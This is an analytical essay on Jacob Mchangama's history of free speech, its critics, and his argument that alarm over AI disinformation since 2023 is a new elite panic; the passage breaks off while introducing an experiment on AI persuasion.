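# Jacob Mchangama's "Free Speech: A History from Socrates to Social Media" and Its Lessons for AI

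## What the book argues about free speech and the fear of new media

*Free Speech: A History from Socrates to Social Media*, by the Danish lawyer Jacob Mchangama, is a history of free speech and censorship from ancient Athens to the online platforms of the early 2020s. Mchangama's thesis is that people in power come to fear free speech wherever it takes hold, most of all when a new medium lets more people speak. Basic Books published the book on 8 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, so his lessons for AI come from what he has written and said since.

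Mchangama spent six years as chief legal counsel of CEPOS, a free-market think tank, and founded Justitia, a Copenhagen think tank that works on human rights and the rule of law. He now directs The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. He recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why this author says free speech is needed now more than ever* that he took free speech for granted while growing up in Denmark. Danes were reminded that free speech could provoke violence in the crisis that began in 2005, when a Danish newspaper printed cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad and violent protests followed abroad. Washington Examiner's *Free speech is the essential liberty, if you can keep it* treats that crisis as part of the national background to the book. The book grew out of "Clear and Present Danger", Mchangama's podcast on the history of free speech, which had listeners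 in more than 120 countries.

### Entropy and elite panic

Mchangama connects the history in *Free Speech* through an idea he calls free speech entropy. He argues that free speech begins to decay once a society introduces it, because the leaders of any political system, however enlightened, "inevitably convince themselves that now freedom of speech has gone too far" and then begin to restrict it. A review by the communication scholar Jansen (2022), *Jacob Mchangama, Free Speech*, quotes a softer phrase from the same opening pages, where the process starts "almost invariably". A single lasting exception would disprove the strict version but not the softer one.

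Mchangama thinks people are psychologically inclined to silence speakers who make others uncomfortable, because they want to be liked, distrust outsiders, avoid quarrels and try to be kind. In HumanProgress' *Free Speech from Socrates to Social Media*, a podcast interview, he compares human nature to software in which intolerance is the default setting, which helped the species survive, and tolerance is a fragile patch. The patch fails easily because free speech seems abstract to anyone whose own voice is safe. He also says in RevDem's *Free Speech, Equality, and Tolerance Are Mutually Reinforcing* that rulers have given many reasons for suppressing speech, but "they all come down to questions of power". Self-interest would explain why a ruler who fears losing office suppresses speech, but not why university trustees or colleagues want a speaker gone. Pressure from people like these is why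 Mchangama thinks a society needs a culture of free speech as well as laws.

Mchangama traces a separate dispute, over who should be allowed to speak, to two ancient cities. In democratic Athens, free-born male citizens, including the poor, debated and voted on laws in the assembly. The Athenians called this equality of speech *isegoria*. They used a broader term, *parrhesia*, roughly "uninhibited speech", for the tolerance that let playwrights mock the gods and Plato teach a philosophy hostile to democracy. Mchangama takes his test of free speech from the orator Demosthenes, who pointed out that people in Athens could praise the constitution of Sparta, their bitter rival, while nobody in Sparta could praise that of Athens. But women and slaves had no voice in the Athenian assembly, and in 399 BCE an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death.

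Ordinary citizens of the Roman Republic had no right to speak in its assemblies, where magistrates and senators did the talking. Romans distinguished liberty from licentiousness, a vice they saw in the Greeks. In *The Endless Struggle Between Censorship and Free Speech*, a review of the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, the lawyer Stephen Rohde (2022) quotes its portrait of Cicero, who wanted free speech for the "best men" of the Senate and despised the artisans and shopkeepers. Mchangama calls the Athenian conception of free speech egalitarian, because it gives everyone a voice in public affairs regardless of wealth or education, and the Roman one elitist, because it puts responsible gatekeepers between the public and what it hears. The Roman vocabulary was still in use in the eighteenth century. In Bristol Ideas' *Jacob Mchangama In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, he says that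 when the British elite of that period condemned "licentiousness", they almost always meant speech they found distasteful or dangerous to the class structure.

Elite panic grows out of this conflict. As long as printing or broadcasting is expensive, gatekeepers keep their position without having to defend it. When a cheaper medium or a bold reform removes that protection, they fear that newcomers will manipulate the masses with dangerous ideas and bring down the social and political order. Mchangama expects such panic "whenever the public sphere is expanded and previously marginalized groups are given a voice". The newcomers have been the poor, foreigners, women and religious or racial minorities, whom gatekeepers have called too credulous, fickle or ignorant to be trusted with public affairs.

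Entropy is a broader idea than elite panic. It requires only some free speech and someone in charge, whereas elite panic requires an established group that stands to lose its position. The jurors who condemned Socrates ruled Athens, but they were ordinary citizens, so their verdict can count as an example of entropy but not of elite panic.

### The printing press and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg developed a way to mass-produce books around 1450, and Europe had some 1,700 printing workshops by 1500. According to the book's figures, which Rohde quotes, these workshops produced 80 million books between 1501 and 1550 and more than 138 million over the next 50 years. A manuscript could be worth as much as a farm in 1424, but by the 1530s a pamphlet cost the same as a loaf of bread.

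The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press at first because it expected uniform printed texts to spread orthodoxy more reliably than ill-educated priests did. Within a few decades it was alarmed. In 1487 Pope Innocent VIII ordered Christendom to stop the misuse of the press for "pernicious writing", and in 1515 Leo X forbade printers to publish anything without prior authorisation. The Church was therefore already worried about print when Martin Luther published his 95 theses against the sale of indulgences in 1517. Luther wrote short, punchy pamphlets in German, with cartoons, and people read them aloud to those who could not read. By 1523 he accounted for a third of all book titles in Germany, according to a summary of one podcast episode by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Even the humanist Erasmus of Rotterdam, who made his living from print, complained in 1525 that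 printers were filling the world with books that were "foolish, ignorant, malignant, libelous, mad, impious and subversive".

Luther had defended his own conscience before the emperor, but he turned on ordinary readers when they drew their own doctrines from his German Bible. In 1528 he urged the authorities in Saxony to ban the books of the Anabaptists, a radical Protestant movement. By 1530 he was promoting the death penalty for sedition and blasphemy, and he later called for synagogues to be burned.

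Mchangama acknowledges that decades of persecution and religious war followed the arrival of the printing press in Europe. In the National Constitution Center's podcast discussion *Free Speech Throughout World History* (2022), he hopes that the digital age will be less disruptive and bloody. This is a large concession, because the churchmen who feared that print would break up Christendom were right. But he argues that censorship failed to reverse the change, and that literacy and the variety of sects led over time to a tolerance that Luther never intended. The podcast contrasts Europe with the Ottoman Empire, where printing failed to take hold, for reasons that scholars dispute. The empire fell behind in literacy and science.

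### England's licensing order and Milton's curse

In 1641 the English Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced book censorship. On 14 June 1643, during the civil war, Parliament brought licensing back. It complained of "false forged, scandalous, seditious, libelous, and unlicensed" papers and ordered that no one print or sell a book without the approval of official licensers. Officers could search premises, destroy presses and arrest authors and printers.

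The poet John Milton answered in 1644 with *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet he published without a licence. He argued that censorship discourages all learning and stops the discovery of truth, because people come to know good through meeting evil and are purified by trial. Yet in the same pamphlet he refused toleration to Catholicism. He opposed control before publication, but was content to send "mischievous" books to "the fire and the executioner" afterward. In 1650 he praised a ban on blasphemy, and he served as a licenser himself under Oliver Cromwell's government.

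Mchangama uses the term "Milton's curse" for people's tendency to defend free speech for views they favour and deny it to others. He finds it in Luther, before Milton, and in twentieth-century revolutionaries. Exile to Siberia under the tsars did not make Stalin tolerant, and the Bolsheviks abolished free speech soon after taking power. Mchangama offers the Levellers, a small group of English radicals in the 1640s who wanted the vote for all men, as a counter-example. They opposed both licensing before publication and punishment after it, and the authorities imprisoned them. In Mchangama's words, quoted in Dahlen's review of the book, *Free Speech*, they argued for "defending the freedoms of both friend and foe".

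This episode supports Milton's curse better than it supports entropy. The old controls had collapsed, and new rulers rebuilt them for their own use. Parliament had not granted a freedom and then regretted it. The end of licensing also counts against any law of decay, because it was permanent from 1695 and followed debates in which members of Parliament cited *Areopagitica*.

### Denmark, 1770 to 1773

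Of the book's examples, Denmark comes closest to a controlled trial. Johann Friedrich Struensee, a German physician, treated the mentally ill King Christian VII, became the queen's lover and by the summer of 1770 was ruling in the king's name. On 14 September 1770 he abolished censorship in Denmark-Norway. Sweden's 1766 press freedom law did not cover religious writing, but Struensee's order had no exceptions. He expected authors to behave as well-meaning patriots in search of the truth.

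Many pamphlets appeared, especially in Copenhagen. *The World's First Full Press Freedom*, a history of these years, describes pamphlets ranging from economic and philosophical treatises to obscenities, libels and threats. Many writers attacked Struensee and his affair with the queen. On 7 October 1771 he had the king issue a second order, which made clear that authors remained liable under the ordinary law codes and forbade printers to publish anyone whose identity they did not know. But conservative courtiers and officers arrested him in a coup in January 1772 and had him executed that spring.

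In Mchangama's brief account, absolutist rulers then took back control of the presses. *Commentary on Abolishment of Censorship in Denmark-Norway* (Evju and Jakobsen, 2023) recounts that the new government drafted a return to censorship before publication and then dropped the plan. Its order of 20 October 1773 instead forbade newspapers to criticise the state and let Copenhagen's chief of police impose fines of 50 to 250 rigsdaler, with no right of appeal. The government soon extended the rules to books and pamphlets. Censorship before publication did not return until 1799, so the reversal remained incomplete for a generation.

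Struensee fits the definition of entropy almost exactly. He was an enlightened ruler who granted free speech and decided within thirteen months that it had gone too far, though he changed his mind because of a threat to himself. The men who overthrew him do not fit it, because they had never believed in press freedom. They belonged to an elite that had lost power under his reforms. This alarm was also brought on by a change in the law rather than a new technology, since print was already more than three hundred years old.

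### Britain after the French Revolution

By the second half of the eighteenth century, even some absolute monarchs accepted that a degree of free speech served progress. But after the French Revolution led to the king's execution and war in Europe, governments across the continent began to treat free speech as sedition.

In Britain the alarm centred on Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man*, which defended the French Revolution and brought the case for democratic reform to a mass readership. Its second part appeared in February 1792. William Godwin's Diary, an edition of the philosopher's journal, records that on 21 May the home secretary presented a royal proclamation promising to "prosecute with severity" the writers and publishers of seditious pamphlets. Prime Minister William Pitt's government suspended habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without trial, and prosecuted several hundred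 people for their ideas. A court convicted Paine of seditious libel in his absence, and crowds burned him in effigy. In 1797 Parliament sharply raised the taxes on printed matter, which made cheap periodicals too expensive for poor readers. The tax increase is good evidence for Mchangama's view that the authorities feared the readers as much as the ideas.

The repression continued after the war. According to Clear and Present Danger's *The Age of Reaction*, the publisher Richard Carlile spent ten years in prison for selling republican and irreligious works, including Paine's, while he and his workers kept publishing and finally wore the government down. Mchangama concludes that the British gradually got used to ideas their rulers had thought no state could survive. Catholics worshipped in public, working men agitated for the vote, and the country did not fall apart. His argument is persuasive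 about the nineteenth century but less so about 1792, when ministers could see what revolution had done in France. Nobody can know how Britain would have fared if Pitt had left Paine's readers alone.

### The telegraph, the radio and the internet

The book gives some shorter examples for later media. In 1858 *The New York Times* worried that the transatlantic telegraph was "superficial, sudden, unsifted, too fast for the truth". Wink records two more examples in *FREE SPEECH*, a reader's notes on the book. Elie Luzac, a Dutch printer who had published an essay defending free expression in 1749, was calling newspaper writers pests of society by the 1780s. Alexander Meiklejohn, an American philosopher of free speech, argued in 1948 that radio as it then operated did not deserve First Amendment protection. These three complaints, all by people who wrote for a living, show that fear of new media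 recurs, but they are much weaker evidence of a drive to censor than a papal order or a police fine.

The whole book leads up to the internet, and Mchangama tells that part of the story through Barack Obama. In 2006 Obama, then a senator, praised the internet as "a neutral platform" on which he could say what he wanted without censorship. Social media later helped him win the presidency. In November 2020 he called online disinformation "the single biggest threat to our democracy". Donald Trump had been elected in the meantime, in 2016, and much of the traditional press and many institutions blamed the result on "fake news". Mchangama considers that explanation vastly exaggerated and calls the reaction a classic case of elite panic. He adds that newspapers and broadcasters had a motive to overstate the harm because they had lost their role as gatekeepers. Germany introduced a law on online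 hate speech in 2017, and the European Union later followed with its Digital Services Act and Britain with its Online Safety Bill.

Another possible explanation for Obama's change of mind is that the internet itself had changed. Mchangama says that the internet of the 1990s was decentralised, and that a few platforms with billions of users now act as choke points. In Rohde's account of the 2020 remark, Obama worried about the internet's "information architecture", which is a complaint about how platforms select and spread what people see. He could have held both opinions without wanting to take anyone's voice away.

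These laws are part of a larger decline that Mchangama calls the free speech recession. He treats the years from the late 1970s to the early 2000s as a golden age. He cites figures from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on their liberties, showing that the share of free countries rose from 32 percent in 1979 to 46 percent in 2003, and the share with press freedom from 25 to 41 percent. The trend then reversed. Media censorship intensified in a record 37 countries in 2019, and he reports that only 13 percent of the world's people enjoyed free speech. His leading example is China, which turned the internet into a tool of surveillance. He attributes most of the damage to authoritarian governments, but accuses democracies of contributing to it.

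### Real dilemmas and bad remedies

Mchangama grants that outbreaks of elite panic "often reflect real dilemmas". Without viral disinformation, he writes, the 6 January 2021 attack on the United States Capitol might never have happened and the response to COVID-19 might have gone better. In the Bristol Ideas interview, he adds that people have used the internet to contribute to genocide, as others used radio in Rwanda. Defenders of free speech therefore owe the victims an answer that does not rely on restriction. His suggestions include investigators who expose propaganda in public and social media that gives users more control over what they see.

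Mchangama disputes that harm from speech justifies censorship. He argues that elite panic often produces policies that worsen the problems they are meant to solve. Campaigns to clear the public sphere of extreme ideas have tended to shut out the poor, foreigners and women, and suppression can give the censored a platform as martyrs, as he argues it did for the Nazis in the Weimar Republic. He cites research that links free expression in democracies with less violent extremism, and a 2017 study that traces far-right violence in Western Europe partly to the "extensive public repression of radical right actors and opinion". After Facebook locked Trump's account in January 2021, it gained almost 150,000 new likes within a week.

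The evidence here is uneven. New likes measure attention, and Trump could no longer post to the people who gave them. A correlation between free speech and social peace may run in either direction, since a peaceful country can more easily tolerate more speech. Mchangama falls back on the burden of proof. He argues that in a democracy that counts free speech as a fundamental right, anyone who wants to limit it should have to show that the limit is necessary and will work. This argument holds even if some restrictions succeed. It requires evidence for each restriction, which the claim that remedies "often" backfire cannot provide for any particular law.

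### From episodes to a law

Popes, Parliament, Struensee and Pitt all issued orders against printed speech, with dates and texts that anyone can check. Each cited the danger that uncontrolled printing posed to religion, government or public order. Their motives varied more than the word "entropy" suggests. The popes had never granted free speech, Parliament was fighting a war, and Pitt was watching a revolution abroad. Only Struensee, who was trying to survive a scandal, clearly introduced a freedom and then restricted it out of fear.

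A law about "any political system" would also have to account for the freedoms that lasted, but a history of struggles over censorship naturally dwells on those that did not. Mchangama's book includes several that lasted. England did not bring back licensing after 1695. In the United States, Congress passed a Sedition Act in 1798, seven years after the states had ratified the First Amendment, and the governing Federalists used it to jail Republican journalists and a sitting congressman. But Mchangama judges this backlash much milder than the European ones. He explains that it had been close to impossible to get an American jury to convict anyone for criticising officials since 1735, when a New York jury acquitted the printer John Peter Zenger of libelling the governor, and that people had grown used to open argument. In the 1950s and 1960s, the civil rights movement won court cases that greatly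 expanded the protection of speech.

If habit and institutions can slow or reverse the decay, then entropy is a tendency that is stronger in some places than others, and Mchangama sometimes describes it that way. In the RevDem interview, he says that respect for free speech "seesaws" through history and warns against treating past episodes as perfect analogies to the present. He thinks the closest parallel to the 2020s, "however imperfect", is the backlash that followed the French Revolution. The main difference, he says, is that the early nineteenth century had no long-established democracies to restrict speech.

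## How reviewers and historians judged the book

Reviewers on the left and the right admired *Free Speech* when it came out in 2022. Rohde, a former chair of the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation in Southern California, called it "smart, insightful, and astute" and particularly liked its attention to medieval Islamic freethinkers and other little-known dissenters. The conservative Washington Examiner found it "engrossing and comprehensive". *Deathly silencing* (2022), in the conservative British magazine The Spectator, judged the book's case persuasive and took it to be aimed at the social justice left. In the left-leaning Observer, Kenan Malik's *Forgetting the Lessons of Free Speech Struggles* (2022) drew on the book to argue that free speech had been central to the fight for social justice, from abolitionists to anti-colonial movements. *The megaphone and the muzzle* (2022),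 in the liberal weekly The Economist, found the book's warning familiar but its account of liberty ebbing and flowing since ancient Greece more distinctive. Jansen, who made the most detailed criticisms, also called the book extraordinary and noted its more than 100 pages of endnotes.

Rohde and Malik already opposed broad censorship, so their praise for the research is better evidence of the book's quality than their agreement with its conclusion. Reviewers disagreed about Mchangama's politics. Jansen notes that Wikipedia calls him a free-market conservative, but she considers him "no ideological foot soldier" because he worries about how much control companies like Facebook have over speech. Roughneen, writing for the Irish news site Gript, thought a passage on falsehoods and the US presidency revealed Mchangama's sympathies.

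### Presentism and the theory of entropy

Jansen accuses Mchangama of presentism, or reading the past through the concerns of the present. Mchangama applies the phrase "fake news" to the American patriots of 1765 and compares Thomas Paine to the Beatles. She thinks these liberties make the history vivid but "may give some historians ulcers".

Mchangama had answered a similar doubt in 2018, in an exchange of essays that opened with his *How Censorship Crosses Borders*. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University who defends hate speech laws, was unsure how much guidance anyone could draw from Athens and Rome. Mchangama replied that Waldron himself had used Locke, Bayle and Montesquieu to understand modern hate speech laws, and that Montesquieu had used the treason laws of Roman emperors in the same way. This shows that the method is respectable, but each comparison still has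 to be justified. A historian can compare the reasons censors gave using only their documents, but has to show that the circumstances are also alike to predict that a new restriction will fail as an old one did.

Jansen also calls free speech entropy a "reductive" psychological theory. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory, because Mchangama sets no time limit for the reaction against free speech and no threshold for how many leaders must join it or how much they must restrict. In almost any country, at almost any time, some official wants new limits. If a freedom survives, a defender of the theory can say that the reaction has yet to come.

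Entropy also cannot mean that free speech declines on balance, because Mchangama thinks it has grown. In the 2018 essay he described a long upward trend since 1859 that even two world wars had not reversed. Malik quotes his remark that Spinoza, Mary Wollstonecraft and Frederick Douglass would call the 21st century "an unprecedented golden age". To be a testable hypothesis, entropy needs a specific prediction, such as that countries which sharply expand free speech are more likely than similar countries to restrict it within ten years. Researchers could check this against Varieties of Democracy, a dataset that scores countries' freedoms over time.

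### The theorists missing from the book

Jansen thinks social theory would have served Mchangama better than psychology. He often writes about the "public sphere" but never mentions Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who did most to popularise the concept. She recommends the economist Amartya Sen, who argues that marginalised groups need both rights and the means to use them. She also wants Mchangama to answer Waldron and the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argue that hate speech can amount to action because it is meant to frighten, harass and marginalise its targets.

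Mchangama's best answer to Waldron is again in the 2018 exchange. He and the political scientist Rasmus Fonnesbaek Andersen had compared scores for press freedom and free expression with measures of social conflict in most states of at least a million people. Stronger protection of speech was associated with less conflict, especially in liberal democracies. The most closed societies were the only ones where they found evidence that loosening censorship could worsen existing conflicts.

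Waldron asked how the study had classified countries such as New Zealand, which are very free but ban the stirring up of racial hatred. He pointed out that among advanced democracies only the United States has no such laws, and that countries start from different levels of racial hostility. The useful comparison would be between Britain with its hate speech law and Britain without it, but nobody can observe the latter. Mchangama conceded that the study measured free speech in general and had not isolated hate speech laws. The study's main finding is therefore compatible with Waldron's position, since most of the peaceful democracies have the laws he defends. Figures on violence also do not measure the fear and exclusion that concern MacKinnon and Waldron. Mchangama, in turn, complained that Waldron had made sweeping claims about the harm in hate speech without trying to document it.

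Mchangama's historical argument against hate speech laws is stronger. Waldron had found it reassuring that human rights treaties ban hate speech. Mchangama replied that communist states had pressed for those bans during the Cold War. A United Nations committee approved the ban that became Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by 52 votes to 19, with 12 abstentions, and almost all the Western democracies voted against it. Eleanor Roosevelt had warned that governments would use such a ban to punish all criticism. The vote shows that democracies once saw a danger in these laws, but not that they were right about what would happen in their own courts.

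### Scale, practical advice and libel

The Economist's reviewer wants legal limits on speech kept to a minimum, but doubts that this is enough. The reviewer argues that families and friends can survive arguments because they share unspoken limits on what anyone may say. Such limits work best in fairly small communities, like the citizens of Athens, and the billions of people online don't share any. A cartoon that seems acceptable to a Scandinavian can look like an invitation to riot in Cairo or Islamabad.

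The same review provides part of the reply, noting that governments that rarely allowed any protest encouraged violent demonstrations during the cartoon crisis, so the riots were not simply a clash between peoples with different norms. The lack of shared norms is also a problem for censors. In a 2015 poll that Mchangama cites, 67 percent of Americans wanted to protect statements offensive to minorities, compared with 27 percent of Germans. Anyone who writes a single rule for a worldwide platform has to overrule one of these publics. Still, neither point explains how people with opposed ideas of the sacred can live with each other online.

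Reaction's *Free Speech a History review* called the book probably the best history of its subject, but said it was "not entirely clear where that gets us". The reviewer asked whether the West should take Russia Today, the Kremlin's propaganda channel, off the air, and how truth can win when conspiracy theories are often more convincing. Mchangama's main remedy is to answer bad speech with more speech, and according to Rohde he cites studies in which this reduced hate speech. He also warns that driving extremists off popular sites makes it harder for police to track future attacks. These suggestions are more useful against scattered extremists than against a state-backed broadcaster.

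Roughneen's complaint that the book never addresses libel is too strong. Reaction quotes a passage saying that English censorship laws dealt mostly with defamation and libel, and the Zenger trial was a libel case. But in both examples, governments used libel law to protect themselves. Free speech is harder to defend when a false story ruins a private citizen, because libel law then protects someone weak.

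### The Weimar fallacy

Many supporters of hate speech laws cite the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler destroyed in 1933. Mchangama uses the term "Weimar fallacy" for the belief that the Nazis rose because the republic tolerated their speech. In *Militant democracy in U.S. law*, the political scientist Thomas Keck links this belief to "militant democracy," a term Karl Loewenstein coined in the 1930s. It refers to the theory that democracies should defend themselves by banning parties that would abolish democracy and restricting those parties' speech. Its advocates often quote the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, who joked that democracy had given its mortal enemies the means to destroy it. Keck agrees with them that the Nazis used free speech "to great effect" before abolishing it for everyone else.

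But the Weimar Republic did restrict Nazi speech. Malik writes that it could shut down newspapers, had what would now be called hate speech laws, and prosecuted hundreds of Nazis. Between 1923 and 1933 the authorities confiscated the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* or took it to court 36 times, and jailed its editor, Julius Streicher, twice. Mchangama adds that the authorities failed to act against violence by Hitler's followers that they should have prosecuted.

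According to Malik, many scholars argue that the judges in these cases sympathised with Nazi aims and treated hate-mongers too leniently, while other studies find that leniency was the exception. He does not settle the dispute, but concludes that the main failure was political rather than legal.

If the courts mostly enforced the speech restrictions firmly, Weimar is a real example of such restrictions failing to stop an extremist movement, although nobody can know whether the Nazis would have risen faster without them. If the courts were lenient, Weimar shows only that weak enforcement fails, and a supporter of militant democracy can reply that Germany never properly tried. Leniency would also complicate Mchangama's contrast between speech and violence, because sympathetic judges could have been lenient towards both. But it would let him argue that hate speech laws depend on the people who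 apply them, since judges who favoured the Nazis would have been poor protectors of Jews under any statute.

The prosecutions therefore refute the claim that Weimar left the Nazis free to say what they liked. Mchangama also argues that censorship helped the Nazis by making martyrs of them, but to show that, he would need evidence that people joined or voted for the party because of the trials.

Germany drew the opposite lesson after the war. *The Future of Free Speech* (Mchangama and Kosseff, 2026) recounts that early postwar laws banned Nazi symbols, propaganda and organisations. In 1960, after a wave of antisemitic graffiti and attacks on synagogues, parliament also made it illegal to incite hatred. An extract in Big Think compares Weimar's attempts to suppress the Nazis with today's measures against the AfD, a far-right party that came second in the 2025 national election. Mchangama and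 Kosseff accept that the AfD differs significantly from Hitler's party. The comparison is a reason to doubt that suppression will work, but historians still dispute how hard Weimar tried to suppress the Nazis, so we can't use it to predict the outcome.

### Dabhoiwala's rival history

The historian Fara Dabhoiwala (2025) gives a much less flattering account of free speech in *What Is Free Speech?*. He argues that it arose and developed less from high principle than from greed, technological change and the insoluble problems of slander and falsehood. He sees it as both a basis of liberty and a weapon of the powerful.

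Mchangama reviewed Dabhoiwala's book for Foreign Affairs in *Who Has Free Speech?* (2025). He called Dabhoiwala's account "profoundly distorted", too hostile to the First Amendment and uncritical of European restrictions. He insisted that over the centuries free speech has been "a genuine engine of emancipation", though he conceded that the Trump administration's swift move from praising free speech to trying to criminalise it might at first seem to prove Dabhoiwala right. In the 2018 exchange he had supported his view with the history of American slavery. Southern states banned abolitionist writing, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions for abolition. Many Northerners who disliked the abolitionists let them speak because they feared that one exception would lead to others.

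In *Watch What You Say*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) also asked Dabhoiwala to consider the harms that free speech prevents. Appiah's opening example is the 1792 trial of Paine.

Much of what Dabhoiwala describes is compatible with Mchangama's history. Selfish printers may have won a freedom that abolitionists later put to good use, and Mchangama uses the term "Milton's curse" to acknowledge that champions of free speech often defended only their own. The two disagree more about policy, and the origins of free speech cannot settle that disagreement. Dabhoiwala thinks American law protects too much speech, while Mchangama thinks European law protects too little.

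### *The Future of Free Speech* and the charge of false equivalence

*The Future of Free Speech*, which Mchangama wrote with the American legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, is about the present. According to the publisher's summary in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, speech rights grew dramatically over a century but have recently begun to unravel, in democracies as well as autocracies. Conklin, in *A Review of The Future of Free Speech*, praises the book's evidence on censorship and notes its argument that court victories for extremists such as the Westboro Baptist Church later protected reporters and civil rights activists.

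Keck, who teaches at Syracuse University, is a "big fan" of the 2022 book but has also disagreed with it. In *Erosion, Backsliding, or Abuse* (2022), he cited it on how autocrats censor the internet, but argued that leaders can turn free speech against democracy and that First Amendment law obstructs reforms that would protect elections. His main criticism of the 2026 book is "false equivalence". He grants that hate speech laws in Germany and Turkey may look alike, but says their effects on free expression and democracy are wildly different. He adds that the European Court of Human Rights already makes this distinction by deferring to stable democracies such as France and Germany when they restrict extremist speech, but not to Turkey or Russia.

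In an April 2026 article for the Journal of Democracy, Mchangama and Kosseff acknowledge that European democracies differ from authoritarian states in having free elections, independent courts and no political prisoners. They present authoritarian states as a warning of where growing restrictions on speech could lead. To support that warning, they would need examples of stable democracies whose speech laws helped turn them into autocracies, since similarities between statutes don't show that this has happened.

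Keck also disputes what the 2026 book says about Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017. The law requires large social media platforms to remove illegal content, in clear cases within 24 hours, or risk fines of up to 50 million euros. Mchangama warned in 2018 that it encouraged private censorship. Facebook already employed more than 1,200 moderators at a German "deletion center", and he wrote that Russia had modelled a law on Germany's. The 2026 book also names Belarus, Turkey, Pakistan and Venezuela among the countries that adopted or considered similar laws. Keck finds many of the criticisms of the German law persuasive, but sees "no real evidence" that it caused the others.

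The order of events proves little, because governments everywhere were worrying about social media. Drafts that cited the German law or copied its wording would be good evidence of borrowing. Such borrowing does happen. In his 2022 essay, Keck himself discusses research showing that Russia and Poland adapted German and French bans on Holocaust denial to punish unwelcome accounts of their conduct in the Second World War. But an autocrat who borrows a democratic law may only want a respectable excuse. Keck also points out that autocrats can copy and abuse judicial review and free speech protections, so democracies cannot give up every law that might be misused elsewhere.

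Keck's objection to arguing from anecdotes applies to both books. He admires the 2022 book's stories of persecuted speakers and retells them in his teaching, but says that stories cannot measure how free a country is. Critics published similar accounts of censorship on American campuses in the 1980s, when Keck was a student. Mchangama made much the same point in 2018, when he complained that debates about free speech relied on anecdotes and invited cherry-picking. The 2022 book partly meets the objection by giving Freedom House figures for the worldwide decline, but those figures cannot show whether any particular German or American restriction did harm.

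Finally, Keck asks why the most speech-protective law in the world has not prevented the new wave of censorship in the United States. The 2022 book suggests an answer. In it, Jansen notes, Mchangama quotes the American free speech advocate Greg Lukianoff, who considers a culture of free speech more important than the First Amendment. But she finds that Mchangama says little about what such a culture consists of or how a country could build one.

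## Fear of AI disinformation as a new elite panic, 2023 to 2026

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, published a survey in which nearly 1,500 experts, executives and policymakers ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. The Independent reported the Forum's warning that AI was supercharging the problem. Mchangama replied within days in UnHerd's *Beware the WEF's new misinformation panic* (2024). He called the fear of AI the third wave of elite panic in the digital age, after the belief that Russian disinformation had decided the 2016 American election and the alarm over falsehoods about COVID-19.

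His argument amounts to this:

1. When a new technology gives the public direct access to information, the old gatekeepers exaggerate the danger.
2. The fear of AI disinformation is another case of this.
3. Measures that governments adopt in such a panic often do more harm than the falsehoods.
4. Therefore governments should doubt the predictions of disaster and refrain from taking new powers over speech.

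To support his claim that measures against disinformation do harm, Mchangama cites 91 laws against false or misleading information that governments around the world passed between 2016 and 2022, some of which led to the arrest of journalists. To show that the danger is exaggerated, he cites studies which found that misinformation makes up a modest share of online content and appeals mainly to a small group of distrustful partisans. One study traced 65 percent of online vaccine misinformation to 12 people. That figure is less reassuring than he suggests, because 12 people using AI could produce much more misinformation.

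Mchangama accepts, as he did in the book, that online lies can do real harm. But he told Rindsberg (2024) that people who overestimate how much these lies affect elections imagine a hypodermic needle injecting falsehood into society, when most of it is diffuse and ineffective.

He also overstates the experts' view when he says they called AI-powered lies the gravest threat to humanity. Over the longer term, they ranked extreme weather and changes to the Earth's systems higher. ASIS International's *In a Vital Election Year, Disinformation Woes Top the Chart* describes another of the Forum's worries, which his article leaves out. Deepfakes, which are realistic AI imitations of real people, make viewers less confident that they can recognise the truth. A politician could then discredit a genuine recording just by asking whether it is fake. Researchers who look only for changed votes would miss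 this kind of damage.

### The 2024 elections

Some 2 billion people voted in 2024. Mchangama and Kosseff collect European officials' warnings from before the elections in *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"*, a Reason excerpt from their 2026 book. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". An unnamed senior official spoke of "tsunami levels" of disinformation. The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory called disinformation campaigns pervasive. The Commission wrote to social media platforms and prepared crisis teams to handle weeks of attempts to discredit the result.

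After the European Parliament elections in June, the Observatory reported no major last-minute incidents. In September the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported no clear evidence that AI disinformation had swayed large numbers of voters or changed a result in the EU, French or British elections. Mchangama and Kosseff compare this with 2019, when the Commission's president also warned of unprecedented interference and the Commission later found no widespread campaign. They also cite a 2023 study that surveyed the same people repeatedly and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian campaign of 2016 and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

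The atomic bomb clearly did not go off. But a lack of clear evidence for an effect is weaker than a measurement showing that the effect was tiny. The 2023 study comes closest to such a measurement among those the excerpt cites, but it concerns a campaign that predates generative AI. Officials could also say that their letters and crisis teams prevented the trouble, but they would have to show what they stopped.

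The excerpt is more convincing about what politicians did next. In July 2024, a month after the quiet elections, Cyprus proposed up to five years in prison for spreading fake news, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, renewed her promise of a "European Democracy Shield". She had said in May that the shield would detect "malign information or propaganda" and have platforms remove it quickly. If officials had been responding only to evidence, a quiet election should have made them less eager for new powers.

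### What the persuasion experiments found

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds came after the 2024 elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which either an AI system or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

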